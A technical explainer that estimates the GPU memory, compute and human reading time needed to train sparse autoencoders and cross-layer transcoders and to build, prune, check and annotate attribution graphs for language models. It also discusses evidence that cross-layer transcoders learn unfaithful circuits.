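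For an SAE with a million latents, 16-bit state may be the safer choice. It needs about 9 GiB more than 8-bit state, for a total of around 65 GiB, which would still fit on the H100. If memory continues to grow in proportion to width, the limit is about 1.3 million latents with 16-bit state and 1.5 million with 8-bit state. In full precision with recomputation, the study reached 524,288 latents.

These limits are lower for larger language models. Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, so a million-latent SAE would need 48 GiB for 16-bit weights and gradients and 8-bit optimizer state. The language model would take another 15 GiB, leaving 16 GiB for everything else. In the Gemma run, everything else took about 25 GiB, so the job probably would not fit unless the researcher removed the language model from the GPU and trained on saved activations.

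The Goodfire study is a company research page that covers one layer in each of two small models, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. The memory figures follow fairly directly from the size of the SAE, but the error ratios depend more on the model, the layer and the software.

Even if the quality holds up, training a million-latent SAE properly on one GPU would take days or weeks. Half a billion tokens provides fewer than 500 per latent, while Koriagin and colleagues' experiments suggest using about 1,200 distinct activations per latent, or 1.3 billion in total. One pass through these would take nearly three days at the measured speed. Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-latent SAEs on 16 billion tokens, which would take about 35 days at the same speed.

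## Why do cross-layer transcoders cost more, and what do they give in return?

With reduced precision, a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B just fits on one H100, but a million-latent CLT does not, even for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The extra weights are all in the decoder, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

### Counting the decoder vectors

In a language model with $L$ layers, a latent that reads at the first layer writes to all $L$ MLP outputs, one at the second layer writes to $L-1$, and one at the last layer writes to a single output. The average is $(L+1)/2$. Each latent also has one encoder vector. With $m$ latents per layer and vectors of length $d$,

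$$\text{weights} = \underbrace{Lmd}_{\text{encoder}} + \underbrace{\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,md}_{\text{decoder}} = Lmd\,\frac{L+3}{2}$$

If the width per layer stays the same, a cross-layer transcoder's decoder grows with the square of the model's depth. Moving from Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) to Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) multiplies the number of decoder vectors by 2.6. Each latent in a per-layer transcoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so for a model with $L$ layers, a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of latents has $(L+3)/4$ times as many weights.

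Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, as for an SAE. With $M = Lm$ latents in total,

$$\text{training FLOPs per token} \approx 3Md\,(L+3)$$

The table applies these formulas to four CLTs. Memory is calculated at 16 bytes per weight, for full-precision training with Adam, and H100-hours are calculated assuming dense arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Language model | Latents in total | Weights | Multiple of per-layer transcoders | Training memory | Tokens | H100-hours |
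|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 20 billion | 4.8 | 0.33 TB | 0.3 billion | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 67 billion | 7.3 | 1.1 TB | 1 billion | 223 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.18 million | 94 billion | 9.8 | 1.5 TB | 3.2 billion | 1,005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 403 billion | 11.3 | 6.5 TB | 3 billion | 4,030 |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 and 3,844 H100-hours for the two Gemma models, about 5% less than the formula gives. They round the number of decoder vectors per latent down to $L/2$. With the same rounding, and without the unneeded error signal at the encoder's input, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ and $7.0 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, within about 1% of their figures.

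Memory determines the minimum number of GPUs a project needs. In the Gemma 2 2B example, the weights, gradients and optimizer state alone would fill 14 H100s, though training would take only 15 hours on that many GPUs at 50% utilisation. A group with one GPU can train per-layer transcoders one layer at a time, but a CLT's layers must all be trained together.

Lower precision reduces memory use somewhat. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) pools the experience of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. It reports that 16-bit weights work well, but that training becomes unstable unless the optimizer state stays in 32 bits with stochastic rounding, though 8-bit state also worked in some cases. With 16-bit weights and gradients and 32-bit optimizer state, the Gemma 2 2B example needs 0.8 TB instead of 1.1 TB.

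### A real run on eight GPUs

The Llama row in the table matches the CLT that Draye and colleagues trained with CLT-Forge. Their run took 136 H100-hours, nearly seven times the estimate, which corresponds to a utilisation of about 7.5%. The true utilisation may be lower, because their library can switch during training to sparse decoding, which requires less arithmetic than the formula assumes.

Traffic between the GPUs takes too little time to explain the gap. For each token, the eight GPUs had to add up their partial reconstructions, 16 vectors of 2,048 numbers. Over 300 million tokens, each GPU would send about 39 TB in 16-bit precision. The links inside an eight-GPU H100 machine carry up to 450 GB per second in each direction, so the transfers would take about a minute and a half of the 17-hour run at full speed, or about 15 minutes at a tenth of that speed.

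More likely causes are waiting for activations from the disk and updating the weights. Adam has to read and rewrite every weight and its running averages after each batch, however small the batch is. For this CLT, this moves about 70 GB through each GPU's memory, which takes at least 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a batch of 1,000 tokens takes about 31 milliseconds at 50% utilisation, so the updates alone would add two-thirds to the time at that batch size. With 10,000 tokens per batch, they would add little.

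The run could not have used ordinary data parallelism, in which every GPU keeps a full copy of the dictionary and processes different text, because a full copy with its optimizer state takes 326 GB. Draye and colleagues instead gave each GPU an eighth of the latents, and found that this also sped up training.

### Traffic between machines

Network traffic becomes a more serious problem when a CLT is too large for one machine. Suppose each GPU holds 2.5 billion weights, which take up 40 GB in full-precision training. The arithmetic takes about 30 microseconds per token at 50% utilisation, whether the weights belong to a per-layer transcoder or a CLT. But the GPUs that share a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B add up one vector of 2,304 numbers per token, while those that share a CLT add up 26 such vectors. A CLT therefore needs $L$ times as much network traffic at equal FLOPs per GPU. Ameisen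 and colleagues advise spending more time optimising this traffic.

Summing numbers across machines sends each number about twice, which comes to 240 kilobytes per token for this CLT. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection between machines takes 19 microseconds to send that much. If the GPUs communicate and calculate at the same time, the transfer can finish during the 30 microseconds that dense training spends on arithmetic, without adding any delay.

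Most of a CLT's arithmetic is in the decoder, so Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse decoding could reduce FLOPs by a factor of up to $L/2$, or 13 for Gemma 2 2B. At that limit, the arithmetic would take a little over 2 microseconds per token, and the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for the network. They did not implement it themselves, but expected it to make the network the more likely bottleneck.

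Splitting the decoder by output dimension instead of by latent avoids most of this traffic. Each GPU then holds a slice of every decoder vector, for example the first 32 of its 4,096 numbers. It can compute its slice of the reconstruction and the error on its own once it has the positions and strengths of the active latents from all the GPUs. For a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active latents per token, the GPUs exchange 360 strengths and their positions instead of adding up 36 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

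On a single machine, the way the transcoder is split across GPUs makes a modest difference to utilisation. Lindsey and colleagues report a test by EleutherAI on four A40 GPUs with 524,288 latents. Utilisation was 47.8% with the decoder split by output dimension and 40% with everything split by latent. A faster program for finding the largest latents raised the 47.8% to 53.8%, so selecting the latents also took a noticeable share of the time.

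Google DeepMind also splits the dictionary across GPUs by latent but simplifies the selection. Each GPU chooses an equal share of the active latents from its own part of the dictionary, without comparing them with latents on other GPUs. But this means a strong latent on one GPU can't displace a weaker one on another. Lindsey and colleagues were unsure whether the loss of quality would outweigh the gain in speed.

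### Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues, at ByteDance, combined sparse decoding with the split by output dimension and timed the result on 128 GPUs. Each step processed 8,192 tokens:

| Method | Step, seconds | Computation and memory access | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything split by latent, dense decoding | 1.025 | 0.800 | 0.224 |
| Decoder split by output dimension, dense decoding | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.101 |
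| Decoder split by output dimension, sparse decoding | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.074 |

Communication took only 22% of the step even in the slowest version, so the network was not the main bottleneck here. The version in the second row uses the same number of decoder FLOPs as the first, but its computation time is almost half as long because it needs less memory access. Each GPU reads and rewrites only a narrow slice of the 36 reconstructions instead of full-length copies.

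According to Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, sparse decoding lowers the arithmetic from 1.1 trillion to 20 billion FLOPs per token, a factor of 56. These totals include an auxiliary loss for dead latents that requires decoding twice. Computation time fell by a factor of only 2.8.

One reason is that sparse decoding makes poor use of memory. A GPU doing dense arithmetic fetches a decoder weight once and uses it for many tokens, but in sparse arithmetic it fetches the weight again for each token that needs it. Lindsey and colleagues could predict the speed of the best sparse programs almost exactly from how long the weights took to fetch. An H100 can fetch about 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights per second, while dense arithmetic at 50% utilisation uses 250 trillion, so sparse decoding is faster only if fewer than about one latent in 150 is active. In practice the threshold is lower. Draye and colleagues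 used 65,536 latents per layer and found that sparse decoding became faster below about 100 active latents, or one in 650. Their Llama CLT fell below that threshold within the first third of training.

At the fastest speed in the table, training on Zhuo and colleagues' 3.2 billion tokens would take 38.5 hours, or 4,900 GPU-hours. Splitting everything by latent would raise that to 14,200 GPU-hours. Both figures are far higher than the 1,005 H100-hours from the dense formula, but the formula leaves out the auxiliary loss, and the GPUs may have been slower than H100s.

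The method is named after its activation function, Cross-Layer TopK, which fixes the number of active latents and so makes sparse decoding simple. An ordinary TopK CLT for this model would keep the 10 strongest latents in each of the 36 layers. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the strongest 360, so it can use more latents in layers where reconstruction is hard. To make the latents comparable, it multiplies each one's activation by the combined length of its decoder vectors.

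The results below are for four CLTs with 32,768 latents per layer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the model's output that runs from the prompt through latents, without passing through reconstruction errors. Each score is an average over 100 prompts.

| Activation function | Active latents per token, all layers | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
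| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from TopK, which lowers the FVU by 4.5 points. Ranking the layers together lowers it by another 0.6. The pooled ranking matters more for the graphs, where it raises the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. BatchTopK had the lowest FVU during training, 26.98%, but it needs fixed thresholds after training, and these were too high for rare latents.

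Better tuning may have improved JumpReLU's result here. Lindsey and colleagues found that it gave the best CLTs on GPT-2, but that it needed more tuning and that poor settings could kill large numbers of latents. ByteDance's version looks badly tuned, since 41% of its latents are dead. The need for tuning is also a fair argument for TopK, because each attempt to tune a CLT of this size could take thousands of GPU-hours.

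Zhuo and colleagues also varied the width per layer from 8,192 to 32,768 and found that FVU falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$. Halving the error would then take

$$2^{1/0.16} = 2^{6.25} \approx 76$$

times as many latents. Starting from their largest CLT, that is 2.5 million latents per layer, 90 million in total and 7 trillion weights. Dense training on the same 3.2 billion tokens would take about 76,000 H100-hours. The widths they tested differ only by a factor of four, so the law may not hold that far. The SAE scaling laws from OpenAI and from the Llama experiments both include a floor that extra width can't lower. If CLTs have a similar floor at around 20%, no width would halve an error of 27%.

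### What the extra decoder vectors buy

The main benefit of a CLT is a simpler graph. Language models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen latents when they used per-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". A CLT replaced the chain with latents at layer 1. In an example graph, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

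Shorter chains also leave fewer places where an explanation can fail. If a per-layer transcoder misses one link, the path ends in a reconstruction error. In another example graph, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

Both comparisons used 10 million latents in total on a model with 17 MLP blocks, so the CLT had five times as many weights. When Ameisen and colleagues instead compared dictionaries trained with the same amount of compute, the CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. A CLT takes more compute per latent, but it needs far fewer latents to reach a given quality, so there are fewer to describe afterwards.

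Lindsey and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of weights. The per-layer transcoders had 131,072 latents per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. CLTs generally achieved higher replacement scores when a few hundred latents or fewer were active per token, though per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". Results on Llama 3.2 1B were similar. The advantage of CLTs at a similar number of weights is fairly consistent but much smaller than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37. Anthropic researchers took part in both studies.

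Even a large CLT is an imperfect substitute for the original MLP blocks. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP outputs in the small model with those of their 10-million-latent CLT, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was most confident. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by adding the CLT's error back in for each prompt, but the error remains unexplained.

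Researchers have tried to get the benefit of a CLT from several designs that need less compute. A skip transcoder is a per-layer transcoder plus a matrix that maps the MLP block's input directly to its output. Across all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, these matrices add 138 million weights, compared with the 58 billion that a CLT with 2 million latents adds. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary ones, but on GPT-2 this did not improve replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the matrix also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had some advantage, but less than CLTs did.

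In an incremental CLT, all latents with the same index share one decoder vector for each layer they write to, whichever layer they read from. It can run with as few FLOPs as per-layer transcoders of the same width. Without a skip matrix, it performed like per-layer transcoders with the same number of weights, but with one it performed about as well as a CLT. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this result. If it held for larger models, matching the quality of a CLT would take much less compute.

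### Do cross-layer transcoders find the real circuit?

The Copenhagen example also shows that a CLT can hide intermediate steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the language model works as the per-layer graph shows, the simpler CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

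Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that training encourages this kind of error. They built a small network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a latent in the second layer. Its eight living latents, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four combinations of inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer straight into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders couldn't take this shortcut and found both steps.

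Sparsity constraints encourage a cross-layer transcoder to use one early latent in place of separate latents in later layers. With TopK, an active latent uses one place in the budget whether it writes to one layer or to 26. The penalty that Anthropic uses with JumpReLU depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, that length grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, while the lengths for separate latents in each layer would add up to $N$. For 26 layers, that is roughly 5 against 26, as long as the penalty is not close to its maximum.

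Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In CLTs that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while comparable per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from latents in the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contributions were spread across the model's layers.

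The two tools can also lead to different conclusions about a behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in any kind of text. Suppressing them made the model answer "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they seem to contribute to the answer. The CLT graph had no equivalent latents and suggested that the model was only looking up a memorised text.

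This evidence against CLTs has limits. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is far easier to learn there than in a language model. For Gemma, nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about the licence. Latents also don't always crowd into early layers. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT used the most latents in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with a peak at layer 16, and Google DeepMind found that the number of latents used generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers. But that final drop fits the argument against CLTs. The last layer of the Qwen CLT had less than one active latent per token, because latents from earlier layers did much of the reconstruction of that layer's output.

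Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful to the model they are trained on. Even in a toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons, a transcoder can learn a different mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 picks a number larger than a given one, and found sensible structure that differed from an earlier analysis of the same task. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to sparsity, a property per-layer transcoders share, because it encourages latents that respond only to a narrow range of inputs.

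One reader of the Lange study argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test of this in the toy network. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different circuits can give the same answer on every input. A researcher who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it needs to tell such circuits apart.

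Ameisen and colleagues checked predictions of this kind by intervening on latents. One layer after the intervention, the effects in the original model pointed in a similar direction to those in the stand-in model used for the graphs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. As CLTs got larger, their predictions became slightly less accurate about the direction of the effects and clearly less accurate about their strength. A wider CLT therefore makes the graph more complete, but apparently not more faithful.

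Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. This adds almost no compute to training, but when Hansen tried it informally on CLTs for Qwen 3, he saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers.

Lange and colleagues also propose making CLTs smaller by letting each latent write to only a few layers, for example five. A latent for Gemma 2 2B would have 4.6 decoder vectors on average instead of 13.5, which cuts the total number of weights by a factor of 2.6. For a model with 80 layers, the factor is about 7. Latents could still skip steps within their five layers, but a concept that persists through the whole model would again need several latents. Lange and colleagues had not yet tested how much of the CLT's advantage would remain.

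## What does one attribution graph cost?

Once the transcoders are trained, computing an attribution graph for a short prompt takes seconds or minutes on one GPU. A researcher then needs hours to read it.

### From prompt to matrix

The program first runs the language model on the prompt. It records the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the model's activations. It also records the input and output of every MLP block, and encodes the inputs with the transcoder to find the active latents.

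The program then builds a stand-in for the model that is valid only for this prompt. It replaces the MLP blocks with latents and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. For each layer and token, it also adds back the transcoder's reconstruction error as a constant, called an error node, so that the stand-in's output exactly matches the model's.

Freezing makes every direct path between two latents linear. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is

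$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},\,t}$$

$a_s$ is the strength of the source on this prompt, and $W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The sum runs from the source's layer, $\ell_s$, to the last layer before the target's layer, $\ell_t$. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. The matrix $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's token affects the residual stream at the target's token, through frozen attention and the residual connections. $W_{\text{enc},\,t}$ is the target's encoder vector, which is applied to the result.

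The edges into a latent add up to its input before the activation function. A latent with an input of 5 might receive 4 from one latent, 2 from another and −1 from an error node.

The program runs one backward pass through the frozen model from the target's encoder vector, which gives the product of $J$ and $W_{\text{enc},\,t}$ at every earlier layer and token without writing out $J$. Multiplying these products by the decoder vectors and strengths of the active latents gives all the edges into that target, which form one row of the matrix. The program needs one backward pass per target rather than one calculation through the model per source-target pair. These passes account for most of the compute.

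### A prompt of 100 tokens

The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base has 360 active latents per token, summed over 36 layers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives 36,000 latent nodes. In 32-bit precision, the matrix of effects between them takes up

$$36{,}000^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.2 \text{ GB}$$

The graph also has 100 nodes for the input tokens and 3,600 error nodes, which bring the matrix to about 5.7 GB. A few more nodes represent the most likely next tokens.

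A backward pass that leaves the weights unchanged takes about two FLOPs per weight per token. For 8 billion weights, 100 tokens and 36,000 targets, the total is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 100 \times 36{,}000 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOPs}$$

An H100 at 50% utilisation would take just under two minutes, which costs about 6 cents at 2 dollars an hour.

The backward pass actually needs much less arithmetic, because it stops at the MLP outputs and skips the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's weights. It also skips the matrices that compute the attention patterns, since the patterns are fixed. Computing with the remaining weights, about 9% of the total, would take 11 seconds. Each pass also covers only the layers before its target, which roughly halves the remaining arithmetic. But these smaller multiplications may not keep the GPU busy enough to reach 50%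 utilisation.

The number of passes depends on L0, not directly on dictionary width. Anthropic's largest CLTs had an L0 of 88 for its small research model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a 100-token prompt would give 8,800 latent nodes for the first model and 23,500 for the second.

### Longer prompts

A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many targets, and each backward pass covers ten times as many tokens. The computation and the size of the matrix therefore grow with the square of the prompt's length. The table shows the upper-bound formula applied to the same CLT, with and without a limit on the number of targets.

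| Tokens | Latent nodes | Matrix between latents | H100 time, all targets | H100 time, 8,192 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36,000 | 5.2 GB | 1.9 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 518 GB | 3.2 hours | 4.4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3.6 million | 52 TB | 13 days | 44 minutes |

The program chooses targets by working backwards from the output. It computes the edges into the output nodes, picks the latents with the most influence so far, computes the edges into those, and continues until it reaches the limit. Latents it never explores count as errors, so a low limit leaves more of the output unexplained. The limit doesn't reduce the number of possible sources, so with 8,192 targets the matrix still takes up 12 GB for 1,000 tokens and 118 GB for 10,000.

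Researchers mostly trace small numbers of short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 prompts because of the compute required, and Zhuo and colleagues call 100 prompts a substantial evaluation. The upper-bound formula gives just over three H100-hours for 100 prompts of 100 tokens each. Either their prompts were much longer or their programs ran well below the assumed speed.

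### Running it on one GPU

Anthropic (2025) released the method as open-source software, with a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents. The library runs on one GPU and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*).

The main memory saving comes from keeping the decoders on disk and loading them only when needed. In 16-bit precision, the whole Qwen CLT takes up 188 GB, more than two H100s can hold, but the decoder vectors of 36,000 active latents take up only about 5.5 GB. With the encoders (9.7 GB), the language model (16 GB) and the matrix, the total is around 37 GB, which leaves half of an H100's memory free.

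The library can also limit the number of targets and process them in batches, so that the GPU reads the model's weights once per batch. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, kept at most 8,192 latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, processed targets in batches of 64 and used 16-bit precision. It still skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or roughly 140 tokens.

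Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models, but give no running times. Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser, offers 15 GB for free on an Nvidia T4. Neuronpedia users need neither code nor a GPU. In 2025 the site could produce graphs on demand for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, run interventions, and show a language model's descriptions of latents.

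Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* advises people doing circuit work to consider transcoders with 16,000 latents per layer instead of 262,000. The wider ones allow a richer analysis but can require a very large amount of computation, especially for larger language models. At equal L0, the extra width adds no backward passes, so memory is probably a large part of the problem. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a full set of per-layer transcoders takes up 3.9 GB at the narrower width and 63 GB at the wider one. Even with the decoders on disk, the wider encoders would need 31 GB.

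### Pruning

A matrix with over a billion entries is useless to a reader, so the program keeps only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. It makes every effect positive and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

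where $I$ is the identity matrix. The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains.

Pruning adds little computation. No path in the attribution graph of a 36-layer model has more than 37 edges, so finding each node's influence on the output takes at most 37 multiplications of a vector by the graph's adjacency matrix.

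Ameisen and colleagues typically kept a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges after pruning. They give the following figures for one acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that comes from latents and tokens rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Nodes that matter more for the output get more weight.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
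|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 saves a great deal of reading but lowers completeness by 0.17. Longer prompts leave much more to read, and even a tenfold reduction would leave 3,600 nodes in the 100-token example.

### Hours of reading

Anthropic states that understanding a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Other researchers estimate one to two hours for an experienced person. Much of the time is spent reading the passages that activate each latent and grouping latents that do the same job. The right grouping depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters.

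Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At two hours per graph, each satisfying account takes about eight hours of work. If a researcher costs 50 dollars an hour, the labour comes to about 400 dollars, while the GPU time for four graphs of 100 tokens costs about 26 cents.

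Some failures come from the method itself, and more GPU time per graph would not help with them. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but cannot show why the model attended to it, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it determined which option was right. In a third case, a request for malware written in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

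### Checking the graph

Checking a graph's predictions by changing latents in the original model takes at most one forward pass per test. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, a full pass takes about 3 milliseconds on an H100 at 50% utilisation.

Real tests are slower. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses such tests to locate edited facts in a model, reports 154,345 measurements in 10.3 GPU-hours on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, or about a quarter of a second each. The CLT was too large for the GPU, so the program had to load the CLT's decoder in slices. At this speed, testing ten groups of latents at three strengths and 36 choices of final intervention layer would take a little over four minutes. Switching off all 36,000 latents in the example one at a time would take 2.4 hours.

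Choosing and interpreting the tests takes more effort. Hanna and colleagues changed Gemma's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by multiplying the latents for Texas by −4 and raising those for California to ten times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that setting a latent to zero is often not enough. They also warn that a test of a direct edge is nearly certain to succeed if attention stays frozen, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Tests are informative when they measure effects that pass through other latents. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs.

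A researcher with only a few specific questions may not need a graph and could run interventions directly instead. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares the two approaches for SAEs on two layers of Pythia-70M, a very small model. On an A100, building a graph and using it to predict the results of 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds, while running the interventions took 2.93 milliseconds. Even if predictions from a finished graph took no time, the graph would save time only after about 170 interventions.

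### Letting a language model read the graph

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automate the grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The model describes each latent using five text examples and the tokens the latent promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential latents into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 latents, and 60 cents for one with around 585.

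They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick out texts that activate the group's latents. With groups of similar size, it scored 81.7% for the automatic groups and 81.8% for the human ones, where guessing gives 50%. In a second test, it had to pick out a member of the group from ten descriptions of latents, and it scored 80.8% for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones. The second test favours the pipeline, which formed its groups from descriptions like these.

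The low price lets researchers search for interesting prompts. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which would cost about 50 dollars at 5 cents each. Another language model rated them, and the researchers read the ten rated highest and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Latents for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

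The method ignores the graph's edges, as well as the layer and token at which each latent is active. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show how the model adds.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes a method for grouping latents by their behaviour. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules sort each latent by where it activates in those variations. A researcher can trace every assignment to a specific threshold and edit the grouping. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. A human annotator had put 21 latents into five groups, with a completeness of 0.70.

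The researchers tested the groups by suppressing the latents for one state and amplifying those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did so for 40 of 49 states with groups made automatically, 38 with groups made by people, and none with random latents. Swaps between any two states worked 73% of the time, and swaps between fictional characters, where the model had to name the author, 78%. The rate fell to 42% for the founders of companies and 19% for painters' first names. All of these are factual questions with two known steps, so the researchers knew which groups to look for before they examined the graph.

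## What does it cost to describe and check millions of latents?

A person or program needs a description of each latent to read or group the nodes of a graph. At five minutes per latent, labelling a million of them by hand would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. In automated interpretation, a language model writes the descriptions from example passages and tests them on other passages.

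### Collecting examples

CLT-Forge, by Draye and colleagues, collects the example passages in a single pass over about 10 million tokens. It divides the latents among several workers. Each worker keeps its share of the encoder vectors on the GPU, computes how strongly its latents respond to each token, and updates a list of the passages where each latent responds most strongly, so the program never has to store every latent's response to every token. CLT-Forge can also write the prompts for the language model during the same pass. The workers save their results in separate databases and merge them at the end, which has less overhead than writing millions of small files.

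Keeping 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent, at six bytes per token, takes 7.7 GB for a million latents. Running Gemma 2 2B and the encoder of a million-latent SAE on 10 million tokens takes a little over three minutes on an H100 at 50% utilisation.

Rare latents may need a pass over more text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, passed 10 million tokens through a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 30% of the latents activated no more than 200 times, and half of those never activated. Most of the silent latents did activate under other conditions. With passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% stayed silent, and with text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% did. Processing more text takes little compute, since 100 million tokens would take about 0.6 H100-hours in the Gemma 2 2B example.

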